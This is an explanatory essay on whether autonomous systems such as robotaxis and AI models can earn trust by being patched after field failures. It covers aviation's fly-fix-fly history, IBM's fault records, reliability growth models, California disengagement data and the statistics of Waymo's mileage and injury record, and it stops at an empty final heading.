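# Deploy-and-patch: can autonomous systems earn trust by being fixed after failures in the field?

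## What deploy-and-patch is and what it has to show

Deploy-and-patch is a way of developing autonomous systems, which act for long stretches without a person approving each step. The developer deploys the system, collects its failures, corrects the software, and offers the resulting record as grounds for trust. Robotaxi companies work this way, and so does OpenAI, which calls its version iterative deployment. Aerospace engineers earlier called the approach fly-fix-fly. Reliability engineers call the reporting and repair part FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that FRACAS still works for AI if engineers rethink what counts as a repair and how to measure use.

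Deploy-and-patch is a repair method, which hardly anyone objects to. It is also a more ambitious argument that people can rely on a system because its developer has fixed the failures it has had so far and its record is improving.

### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a company makes a robot that carries linen and medicines along hospital corridors, and releases it to ten hospitals. For monitoring, each robot logs its sensor readings and every sudden stop, and staff have a button for reporting trouble. When a robot rolls into a glass door, a nurse presses the button, which sends the company an incident report with the log attached.

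Someone there now decides how urgent the report is, a step called triage. The collision hurt nobody, but the same robot passes patients on crutches, so the report gets high priority. Diagnosis comes next. The engineers find in the log that low sun was coming through the glass. The camera registered open space while the ultrasonic sensor registered an obstacle, and the software followed the camera. They write a patch that stops the robot whenever the two sensors disagree. To validate it, they replay the logged approach to the door, then rerun all their older tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The patch goes to one hospital first and, after two weeks without problems, to the other nine. Monitoring then resumes on robots running the changed software.

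The fault in this story is the rule that favoured the camera. Every robot had that rule from the first day, including robots that never came to a sunlit door. The failure is the collision. If the nurse had grabbed the robot just short of the glass, the company would have had a near miss, which would have led its engineers to the same fault without a collision. Attribution means tracing the failure back to its cause, and it can go wrong. An engineer in a hurry might have blamed a dirty lens and told the hospital to clean it. The patch might also introduce a new fault, which engineers call a regression. For example, if steam from the kitchen confuses the camera, the patched robot may stop and block a corridor that the old one would have passed through.

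Judging a patch also requires knowing the exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Suppose the robots hit six doors in 12,000 hours before the patch and two in 8,000 hours after it. Dividing failures by exposure shows that the failure rate fell from 0.5 to 0.25 per thousand hours. If the robots had run for only 4,000 hours after the patch, the rate would still be 0.5, and the drop from six collisions to two would reflect only the shorter running time. Pan and colleagues point out that a count without exposure is not a rate, whether exposure is measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls (an AI agent's requests to other software). They illustrate this with records from four companies that tested self-driving cars in California between 2017 and 2019. The companies rank differently by the number of times their cars dropped out of autonomous mode than by the number of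 such events per mile.

The hours also have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. Thousands of robot-hours logged on grey winter afternoons provide almost no exposure to the sunlit-door fault.

### Improving a system and showing that it is reliable enough

Engineers call a falling failure rate reliability growth, and statisticians have models that project it forward. Whether the system is reliable *enough* is a separate question that requires a threshold. Suppose the hospitals will accept one injury per million robot-hours, and the patched robots have run 8,000 hours without injuring anyone. Robots with ten times that injury rate would still get through 8,000 hours without an injury about nine times in ten. The company may well have removed its most common fault and still know almost nothing about the injury rate.

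Patching also makes earlier evidence less relevant. The 12,000 hours before the patch come from a version of the robot that is no longer in use, and the faster a developer patches, the smaller the share of its record that comes from the current version. Pan and colleagues treat every software or policy change as a repair, and hold that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. The methods described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) can carry an old record across a change, but they rely on the assumption that the change was an improvement, which is much of what the developer is trying to establish.

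### Fly-fix-fly and the origin of system safety

Aviation used deploy-and-patch for its first decades. Designers built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until it crashed, fixed it and flew it again, as *History of System Safety* (2018) recounts. A textbook chapter, *The History of System Safety*, adds that the method worked best with aircraft that flew low and slow.

Engineers were unhappy with deploy-and-patch by the 1940s. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes a paper that William Stieglitz presented in 1946, arguing that manufacturers must design safety into airplanes just as they design in performance. But system safety became a discipline only with ballistic missiles. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes the Atlas F, a liquid-fuelled missile that the US Air Force kept in underground silos. Within eighteen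 months of the fleet of 71 becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during testing. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had none. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. Each designer had been responsible for the reliability of his own component, and problems at the interfaces between components had gone unnoticed.

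System safety engineering grew out of those losses. Its practitioners start by looking for hazards, or conditions that could lead to harm, while the system is still being designed. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the Air Force issued its first system safety specification for ballistic missiles in April 1962. That autumn the director of the Minuteman missile programme wrote system safety into a contract, and in 1969 a military standard, MIL-STD-882, extended the approach to all the US armed services. The agency described the change as "identify-analyze-control" replacing fly-fix-fly.

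The evidence that the new method prevented accidents is weak. The handbook compares two Navy aircraft. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, and the F-14, whose airframe had such a programme, had 5.77. The agency concedes that this proves little, because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions. Its cost figures are a stronger argument for prevention. Between the mid-1950s and the late 1980s, the Air Force's mishap rate fell from over 10 per 100,000 flight hours to under 2, while its annual losses rose from around $100 million to nearly $1 billion. Some of that rise may be inflation. Still, accidents were becoming rarer and more expensive, which made them a worse way to learn about safety.

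System safety added a search for hazards before deployment, but it still relied on reports from the field to fix problems that appeared later. Jerome Lederer, who later headed safety at NASA, wanted more of these reports. In 1951, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, he called for "a place where personnel can confess without being ridiculed or punished" about near-accidents.

### Why developers still choose it

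The best argument for deploy-and-patch is that nobody can simulate the whole world. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that only deployment at scale can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but doubt about its safety is the reason not to deploy it. They imagine a generous test programme, with 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a more than one in three chance of being absent from those recordings, and the simulation can hardly reproduce what nobody knew to include. Because there are many kinds of rare event, a large fleet will keep encountering them.

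OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes much the same argument for AI models. The company does not expect to predict every problem from theory, and it wants to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and gives people access to the benefits. It also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This concession is larger than it may look, because each new release can differ a good deal from the last.

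If a self-driving car really is safer than a human driver, people also die on the roads while it waits for more tests. Koopman and Wagner call this a prime motive for deploying quickly, but they warn that a premature release could make the losses worse. They propose accepting less certainty at release in exchange for much stricter duties afterwards. The developer would test as far as is practicable, follow rigorous engineering practice, and investigate every incident, including near misses. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, so a developer that studies them can learn faster than the harm accumulates. Koopman and Wagner insist that a developer may not set a low bar for the first release on the promise that updates will fix the bugs, which rules out much of what people might mean by deploy-and-patch.

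The remaining reason is specific to software: one correction reaches the whole fleet. A human driver who learns from a crash improves one driver.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, made this case in 2023 with an example. On 23 March, one of its driverless cars ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph, damaging the car's front fender and injuring nobody. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a blog post that Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023) attributes to the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, describes the company's response. A team began working on the problem in under an hour. The bus had two sections connected by a joint, and as it pulled out, the rear section hid the front one from the car. The software kept predicting the path of the hidden front section and assumed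 the rear would follow, so when the bus slowed, the car braked too late. Within two days, Cruise had written, tested and installed an update across the fleet.

Cruise then filed a recall, a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By then, every affected car already had the new software. Vogt expected such recalls to become "commonplace" and saw that as a strength, since the entire fleet improves each time.

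This is about as well as a cycle of failure and repair can go, but two details complicate it as an argument for trust. First, the fault was a regression that Cruise had introduced with a software update. Vogt did not mention this in the post, but Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the fault to a release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Second, to show that the problem was rare, Vogt cited extensive simulation and over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. That mileage covers all versions of the software up to the crash. The relevant figure is the distance driven near articulated buses after the 12 January release, which Cruise did not give in either document.

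### Five conditions

A developer can conclude from an improving record that people can rely on the system only if five things are true. Any one of them can be false even if the other four are true.

1. Faults that nobody has seen yet add little risk, and exposure is large enough to show it. Patches remove the faults that have turned up, while trust depends on the ones that haven't. The Air Force Safety Agency calls this remainder unidentified risk: "It's real. It's important. But it's not measurable." IBM's failure records and Waymo's mileage test how far a developer can bound it after all.

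2. Failures reach those who can fix them. Fewer reports may mean a safer robot, or nurses who have stopped pressing the button. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends reporting channels that cost people little effort, and set routines for turning what they report into changes. Cruise had it easy with the bus, since it owned the cars. The US crash-reporting order and the failure reports on medical devices test the condition where the information has to pass between organisations.

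3. The developer identifies the cause correctly. Sometimes there is no broken part to find. Leveson cites the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose components all worked as specified. NASA lost it through an interaction between the sensors on its landing legs and the software that shut down its engines. The Therac-25 radiation machine tests this condition, and so do Tesla's Autopilot crashes, where driver and software share the causes.

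4. The patch removes the fault and adds none. With machine-learned components this is hard to check, because retraining can shift behaviour far from the case that prompted it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a phased release for that reason. The price is that several versions may be running at once, which muddies the record. Waymo's fix for school buses is the test here.

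5. The harm done before the patch is bearable. Cruise paid for its lesson with a fender; the Air Force lost four missiles and their silos. In the view of Koopman and Wagner, no developer should put out a car it suspects of being unacceptably dangerous and wait for several fatal crashes before acting. The Patriot missile and the Boeing 737 MAX test this condition with deaths that came before the fix, and OpenAI's repairs to its chatbot and agents test all five together.

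## What IBM's field records show about fixing reported faults

In the early 1980s, IBM's customers regularly received fixes for software faults that other customers had encountered. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (*IBM Journal of Research and Development*, January 1984), Edward Adams of IBM examined whether customers should install these fixes before the faults affected them (preventive service) or wait until they did (corrective service). To compare the two, he had to estimate how often each fault would occur if left unfixed, and anyone deciding whether to trust a patched system needs the same estimate.

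### How often a single fault strikes

Adams had a record of how much customers used their machines because IBM charged them by usage, as Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?*. Most collections of software faults include no measure of use. Jones also calls Adams's data set tiny, though it is one of the few that are public.

The records covered nine products. Adams assumed that each fault causes problems at random, at its own rate per unit of running time. For example, if customers have together run a product for 6,000 months and twelve of them have reported the same fault, that fault has caused a problem about once every 500 months. If only one customer had reported it, the estimate would be once every 6,000 months, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Adams therefore estimated a distribution, meaning the share of a product's faults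 that cause problems at each rate.

That distribution was extremely wide. In each of the nine products, about a third of the faults were in the slowest class, where a single user would meet a given fault about once in 5,000 years of running. Around 1% of the faults or fewer were in the fastest class, where a user would meet a given one about every nineteen months. One fault from the fastest class causes as many problems as some 3,000 from the slowest.

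The 5,000-year figure comes from pooling the running time of many machines, on the assumption that 5,000 machines running for a year are as informative as one machine running for 5,000 years. It also depends on the fitted distribution, because faults this rare each produce very few reports.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a small number of faults that cause frequent failures, which turn up early in a product's service life. For most faults discovered after the code had seen hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical user would do better to wait than to install the fix right away. A hundred customers running a product continuously accumulate 300 months of use in one quarter, so a product can reach that point soon after release.

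Waiting makes sense because fixes take effort to prepare, distribute and install, and because they can introduce new errors. Suppose a fix removes a fault that would cause a user one problem every 5,000 years, but has a 1% chance of adding a fault that causes one every ten years. On average, the fix prevents 0.0002 problems a year and adds 0.001, five times as many.

This advice doesn't carry over directly to autonomous systems. Adams's calculation counts problems, and it works for a customer who can tolerate an occasional one. If a rare fault can kill someone, a user might well want the fix anyway. The developer's position also differs from the user's, because a fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years on one machine occurs about twice a year across 10,000 machines.

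### From a list of failures to a growth curve

Developers can use reliability growth models to estimate, from the failures recorded so far, how much further the failure rate is likely to fall as they keep fixing faults.

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* describes each fault as covering some region of all the inputs the software could receive. The software fails when it receives an input in that region, so a fault's failure rate is the chance per hour of that happening. For the hospital robot that drove into a glass door, the region was the set of approaches to glass with low sun behind it. The system's failure rate is the sum of the rates of all its remaining faults, so removing a fault lowers the total by that fault's rate.

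Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the earliest growth models in 1972. Its formula for the failure rate is:

λᵢ = φ (N − i + 1)

Here λᵢ is the failure rate while the system is waiting for its i-th failure, N is the number of faults at the start, and φ is the failure rate of each fault. With ten faults that each fail at 0.001 per hour, the system starts at 0.010 failures per hour, so the average wait is 100 hours. When the engineers fix the first fault, the rate drops to 0.009 and the average wait grows to 111 hours. When one fault is left, the average wait is 1,000 hours, and fixing that fault brings the rate to zero.

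Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto replaced the steps with a smooth curve in 1979:

m(t) = a (1 − e^(−bt))

λ(t) = a b e^(−bt)

In these formulas, t is the operating time, m(t) is the expected number of failures up to that time, and λ(t) is the failure rate at that time. The constant a is the number of failures that would occur if operation went on forever, b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure, and e is about 2.718. If a is 10 and b is 0.001 per hour, the expected number of failures in the first 1,000 hours is 6.3, and the failure rate falls from 0.010 to 0.0037 per hour over that time.

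An engineer using either model finds the constants that best fit the times of the failures so far. These are N and φ for Jelinski-Moranda, and a and b for Goel-Okumoto. The fitted model then estimates how many faults remain and what the failure rate will be after another month of testing.

Both models assume perfect repair, in which every failure leads immediately to the removal of the fault that caused it and the correction adds no new fault. They also assume representative use, meaning that future inputs arrive with the same probabilities as the inputs that produced the data. The hospital robot's winter hours don't meet this condition for summer use.

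Less obviously, the models assume that every fault is equally likely to strike, since φ and b have no subscript for the individual fault. Adams found the opposite. Nagel and Skrivan's *Software Reliability* (1982) had already tested this assumption by running software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The times between failures followed the exponential pattern that the models assume, but the failure rates of individual faults varied widely. Nagel and Skrivan thought this variation invalidated many of the popular models. In their experiment, each correction reduced the failure rate by a roughly constant proportion, so early fixes did far more good than late ones. In Jelinski-Moranda, each correction reduces the rate by a constant amount.

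An unrealistic model can still predict well a short way ahead. Tandem Computers (1996) evaluated nine growth models and found that the simple exponential one, the form Goel and Okumoto used, was the most stable and predicted best. Its engineers needed only weekly data and could use raw problem reports without first identifying rediscoveries of known faults. But they had to measure testing by processor time, because calendar time and the number of test cases gave results they didn't find credible. This is a practical reason to take exposure seriously.

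Jones is more sceptical in *Good enough reliability models*. He argues that there is too little data to be confident that any of the many proposed models consistently predicts better than the others, and he doubts that the field has progressed beyond Nagel and Skrivan. Tandem's result is good evidence that a growth model can help a company manage its testing, but it is little evidence about predictions that run far beyond the data.

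### Ten frequent faults and a thousand rare ones

An invented example shows why those long predictions are risky. Suppose a system starts with ten frequent faults, each causing 0.001 failures per hour, and 1,000 rare ones, each causing 0.000001 failures per hour. Together, the frequent faults cause 0.010 failures per hour and the rare ones 0.001, so the initial rate is 0.011.

If repair is perfect, engineers remove every fault once it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate λ causes no failure in t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the system's failure rate after t hours is λ e^(−λt). The sum of these contributions over all 1,010 faults is the system's expected failure rate.

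| Hours of operation | From the frequent faults | From the rare faults | Total failures per hour | Faults fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | about 20 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.00090 | 0.00090 | about 105 |

In the first 10,000 hours, the engineers make about twenty fixes and cut the failure rate by a factor of eleven. Over the next 90,000 hours they make about 85 more fixes, but the rate falls by only about 9%, because a great many rare faults remain and each fix removes only a tiny part of the failure rate. Even with perfect repair, halving the contribution of the rare faults takes nearly 700,000 hours from the start.

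Extrapolating from the early success would badly overestimate the system's reliability. A Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 10 and b = 0.001 describes the frequent faults exactly but leaves out the rare ones. After 10,000 hours, it predicts one failure in about 2.2 million hours, while the system actually fails about once in 1,000 hours. An attentive engineer would notice the problem by then, because rare faults would have caused around ten failures and the failure rate would be leveling off. But someone who made the prediction after the first few hundred hours would have had almost no evidence of the problem.

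The example is also quite favourable to patching. If a few of those 85 later fixes had introduced a fault of the frequent kind, the system could have got worse, because a single such fault adds 0.001 failures per hour, roughly doubling the rate.

### A ceiling on the remaining failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to say something about the long run without extrapolating from past failures. They noticed that after t hours of operation and repair, very frequent faults have almost certainly gone, while very rare ones contribute little even if they are all still there. The most troublesome fault lies between the two. The expression λ e^(−λt) is largest when λ equals 1/t, so no single fault can contribute more than 1/(et) on average. If the system started with N faults, its expected failure rate is therefore at most:

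N / (et)

For the system with 1,010 faults, this ceiling is about 0.037 failures per hour after 10,000 hours, or 37 times the expected rate. After 100,000 hours it is about four times the expected rate. After a million hours both are about 0.00037 per hour, because by then the rare faults contribute as much to the failure rate as faults of any rarity could.

The ceiling also falls only in proportion to operating time, so a tenfold improvement in what the developer can claim requires ten times as much operating time. Calculating the ceiling requires a value for N, which Bishop and Bloomfield suggest estimating independently, for example from the number of lines of code. It is hard to see how anyone would do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes mostly from training.

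Their analysis is useful for seeing what happens when the assumptions fail:

- If engineers need several failures to diagnose each fault, the ceiling rises in proportion. Three failures per fault means a ceiling three times as high.
- If a correction introduces a new fault, the clock for that fault starts on the day of the correction. Over a long enough period this makes little difference, provided the developer stops adding new ones.
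- If the system moves into a new kind of use, its exposure there starts at zero, and the failure rate can jump until the developer has found the faults that this use brings out.

In Bishop and Bloomfield's field data on telephone switches, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times what the theory guaranteed, but it also dropped after the switches had seen extensive use. They connect the drops to new installations, where a different configuration or pattern of calls may have triggered faults that had not appeared at earlier sites. A robotaxi company faces a similar risk when it opens in a new city.

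The researchers are fairly optimistic about their theory. In experiments on a set of programs with 31 known faults, most of the observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one time far below it came from a fault that a correction had introduced. But they acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from high-volume industrial systems, where the assumptions are most likely to hold. They think ordinary growth models work over the short term but lose their predictive power when the period being predicted is orders of magnitude longer than the period observed.

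### Four driverless-car companies in California

Public-road tests of driverless cars provide data for trying growth models on an autonomous system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has published the companies' test data, including disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode during a test, for instance when the safety driver takes the wheel or the software hands over control. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) describe in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* how statisticians treat each disengagement as a failure and miles driven as the exposure.

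Besides ranking four companies by disengagements per mile, Pan and colleagues looked for a trend in the 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox had between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company they modelled the number of disengagements in a month as:

expected disengagements = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here t is time in months, α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the trend. If β is negative, the rate per mile is falling, which is reliability growth. For example, if β is −0.05, the rate falls by about 5% a month.

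| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

The ranges in the last column extend about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Cruise and Pony AI were improving by this measure, and Cruise's trend was a fall of roughly 80% over the two years. Zoox shows no trend, but it had driven only about 98,000 miles, judging by its count and rate, so a real trend could easily have gone undetected.

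Waymo's result depends on how the analyst handles random variation. A simple Poisson model treats disengagements as independent events, so the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean. Under this model, Waymo's estimated trend of −0.021 has a standard error of 0.011. The estimate is nearly two standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement.

But Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that a Poisson model allows, which is called overdispersion. This could happen if several disengagements came from one troublesome route, or if the mix of cars changed from month to month. Pan and colleagues therefore used a quasi-Poisson model, which keeps the same estimate but multiplies its standard error by the square root of the ratio of actual to expected variance. For Waymo, that factor is about 1.4, which raises the standard error to 0.016. The estimate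 is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, well within what chance could produce.

Waymo's estimated trend would mean a 40% fall in the disengagement rate over the full two years, but the same data are compatible with a fall of about 70% or a rise of more than a quarter. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate of the four companies, though not the steepest improvement. Pony AI's rate over the period was almost three times as high, and Zoox's was about seven times as high. Waymo may still have been improving, but with less to gain from each fix because it had already removed its frequent faults. That would fit the pattern in Adams's records. Differences in routes or in the instructions to safety drivers could also explain the result, and monthly totals aren't enough to show which explanation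 is right.

The quasi-Poisson correction allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it, and monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. An earlier analysis that Pan and colleagues cite modelled the cars separately and also found reliability growth for some of the companies.

### What a disengagement leaves out

A more basic problem with the California data is that disengagements are a poor measure of danger. A safety driver who takes over because a cyclist looks unpredictable may be interrupting a car that was about to behave well, yet the takeover counts as a failure. If the car passes the cyclist far too closely and the driver doesn't react, no disengagement is recorded. Pan and colleagues make this second point when they warn that the measure depends on a human and misses hazardous behaviour that doesn't lead to a takeover.

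The measure can also change when the software has not. Drivers who have come to trust the car may intervene later. A company that sends its cars to difficult junctions to look for faults will record more disengagements than one that stays on quiet roads, so the company on quiet roads would look more reliable even though it might be learning less.

Disengagements are useful because there are enough of them to analyse. Collisions are rarer and more severe, and Pan and colleagues advise against pooling the two without an explicit model of severity. If the same faults cause both, the collision rate may well fall along with the disengagement rate. But if most disengagements come from hesitating at double-parked vans, and the worst collisions come from misjudging a pedestrian after dark, fixing the hesitation would greatly reduce the disengagement rate without making pedestrians any safer.

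### Why growth curves say little about rare failures

Growth models are a reasonable basis for limited trust when failures are frequent. Cruise's 154 disengagements were enough to show an improvement, even after allowing for extra variation. A developer with such data can say that these failures are becoming less common per mile, and can expect the trend to continue for a while if the repairs hold and the cars keep driving in similar conditions. This helps the developer decide whether a test programme is working, or which patches to write first.

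A rare fault has probably shown itself once its failure rate multiplied by the hours of exposure is well above one. When that product is far below one, the record contains almost no information about the fault. Suppose that one of the 1,000 rare faults in the invented system can kill someone. After 100,000 hours the product is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance that the fault has never caused a failure and is still in the software. The risk of that death is therefore probably the same as on the first day, even though the system's overall failure rate has fallen twelvefold.

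The best reply, from Koopman and Wagner, is that a large fleet will keep running into rare events. A thousand of these systems running around the clock log nearly nine million hours a year, so a fault that causes a failure once in a million hours will almost certainly have appeared by then. With perfect repair, nearly all of the 1,010 faults would be gone. But unless a near miss reveals the lethal fault first, the developer finds it only when it causes a failure. About a thousand corrections also have to be made correctly while people are using the software.

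The developer can't tell in advance from a growth curve whether such a fault exists. That requires evidence about the severe failures themselves. When there have been few or none, the calculation has to start from how much the system has operated without them.

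## What Waymo's mileage can and cannot prove

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page, which compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. Other operators release little or no mileage, so this is the best public record for judging how much a developer can prove by driving. It is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths.

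### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and that deaths happen at random at some unknown rate of λ per mile. The chance of covering n miles without one is e^(−λn). If λ is high, that chance is tiny, so a clean record makes a high rate hard to believe. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is:

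e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a fleet has driven a given number of miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about three divided by that number, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After a million miles without a death, the operator can rule out rates above about three per million miles with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the operator can't establish that from the mileage alone.

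The same formula gives the distance a fleet needs to drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2, the distance would fall to 250 million miles.

Those miles have to be free of deaths. After one death the three in the formula becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3. Even a car with one-fifth the death rate of human drivers would have a 45% chance of being involved in at least one death over 275 million miles.

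Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to support stronger claims:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

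The estimate in the second row requires so many miles because random variation in a count, relative to its size, shrinks slowly as the count grows. To estimate its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the fleet has to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

The third row comes from the formula:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's lower rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, proving a small improvement takes a very large number of miles.

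Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe enough by test-driving them before release. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, would cover about 22 million miles a year. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in less than six weeks. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about sixteen months and 11 billion would take more than fifty years. Waymo has these miles because it released its cars to the public, so the miles can't have justified the release.

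### What software engineers had worked out by 1993

Two papers from 1993 had reached the bleaker conclusion that testing could not feasibly demonstrate the reliability required of software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London wrote *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A typical target for an airliner's flight controls is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

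Butler and Finelli found no way around the problem. Reliability growth models still need an impossible amount of testing to support a claim about such low failure rates. Redundancy can reach those rates on paper, but the calculation assumes that programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. In experiments, however, different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that failures are independent at these rates would take as much testing as measuring the low failure rate directly.

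Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. They found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, eased this limit but did not remove it.

Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about one death per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the rate the aviation target allows. A large fleet can accumulate the necessary hours in a year or two, provided its operator doesn't change the system during that time.

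Strigini defended the RAND result in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini explained that the result assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same, and that the distance driven without an accident is the only evidence of safety. Developers, however, change their systems and have other evidence of safety.

### Counting evidence from before release

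Strigini and others have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines evidence from before release with evidence from operation. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, an assessor has to give a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can do honestly. The conservative version requires much less of the assessor, for instance only the statement that, given the design analysis, simulations and track tests, there is a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than some target ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

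Suppose the aim is to show that the rate is below a limit p, which is higher than ε. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the target only just meets it, and a car that misses it has a rate barely above p, where a clean record is still quite likely. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is no higher than p is therefore at least:

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−(p − ε)n))

Take p as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as one-tenth of it. The distance needed to reach 95% then depends on how confident the assessor was at the start:

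| Initial confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. Strong initial confidence greatly reduces the miles needed, and an assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs none. So the method can make good use of engineering evidence, but someone still has to show that this evidence justifies the starting confidence. For a car driven mostly by trained neural networks, showing this may be as hard as driving the miles.

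### Waymo's injury record

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers without relying on prior evidence. The figures below cover driving through June 2026 on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human rate.

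| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touched its car, regardless of fault. Its human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the injury row, Waymo also raises the human figure, because US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

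The comparison also depends on whether the human benchmark is a rate of crashes or of crashed vehicles. Crashes in the police data involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

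Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's current page applies the same methods to almost five times as many miles, but reviewers have not checked each new set of results.

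Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer cars are unlikely to be the main reason for Waymo's better results.

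### An independent check

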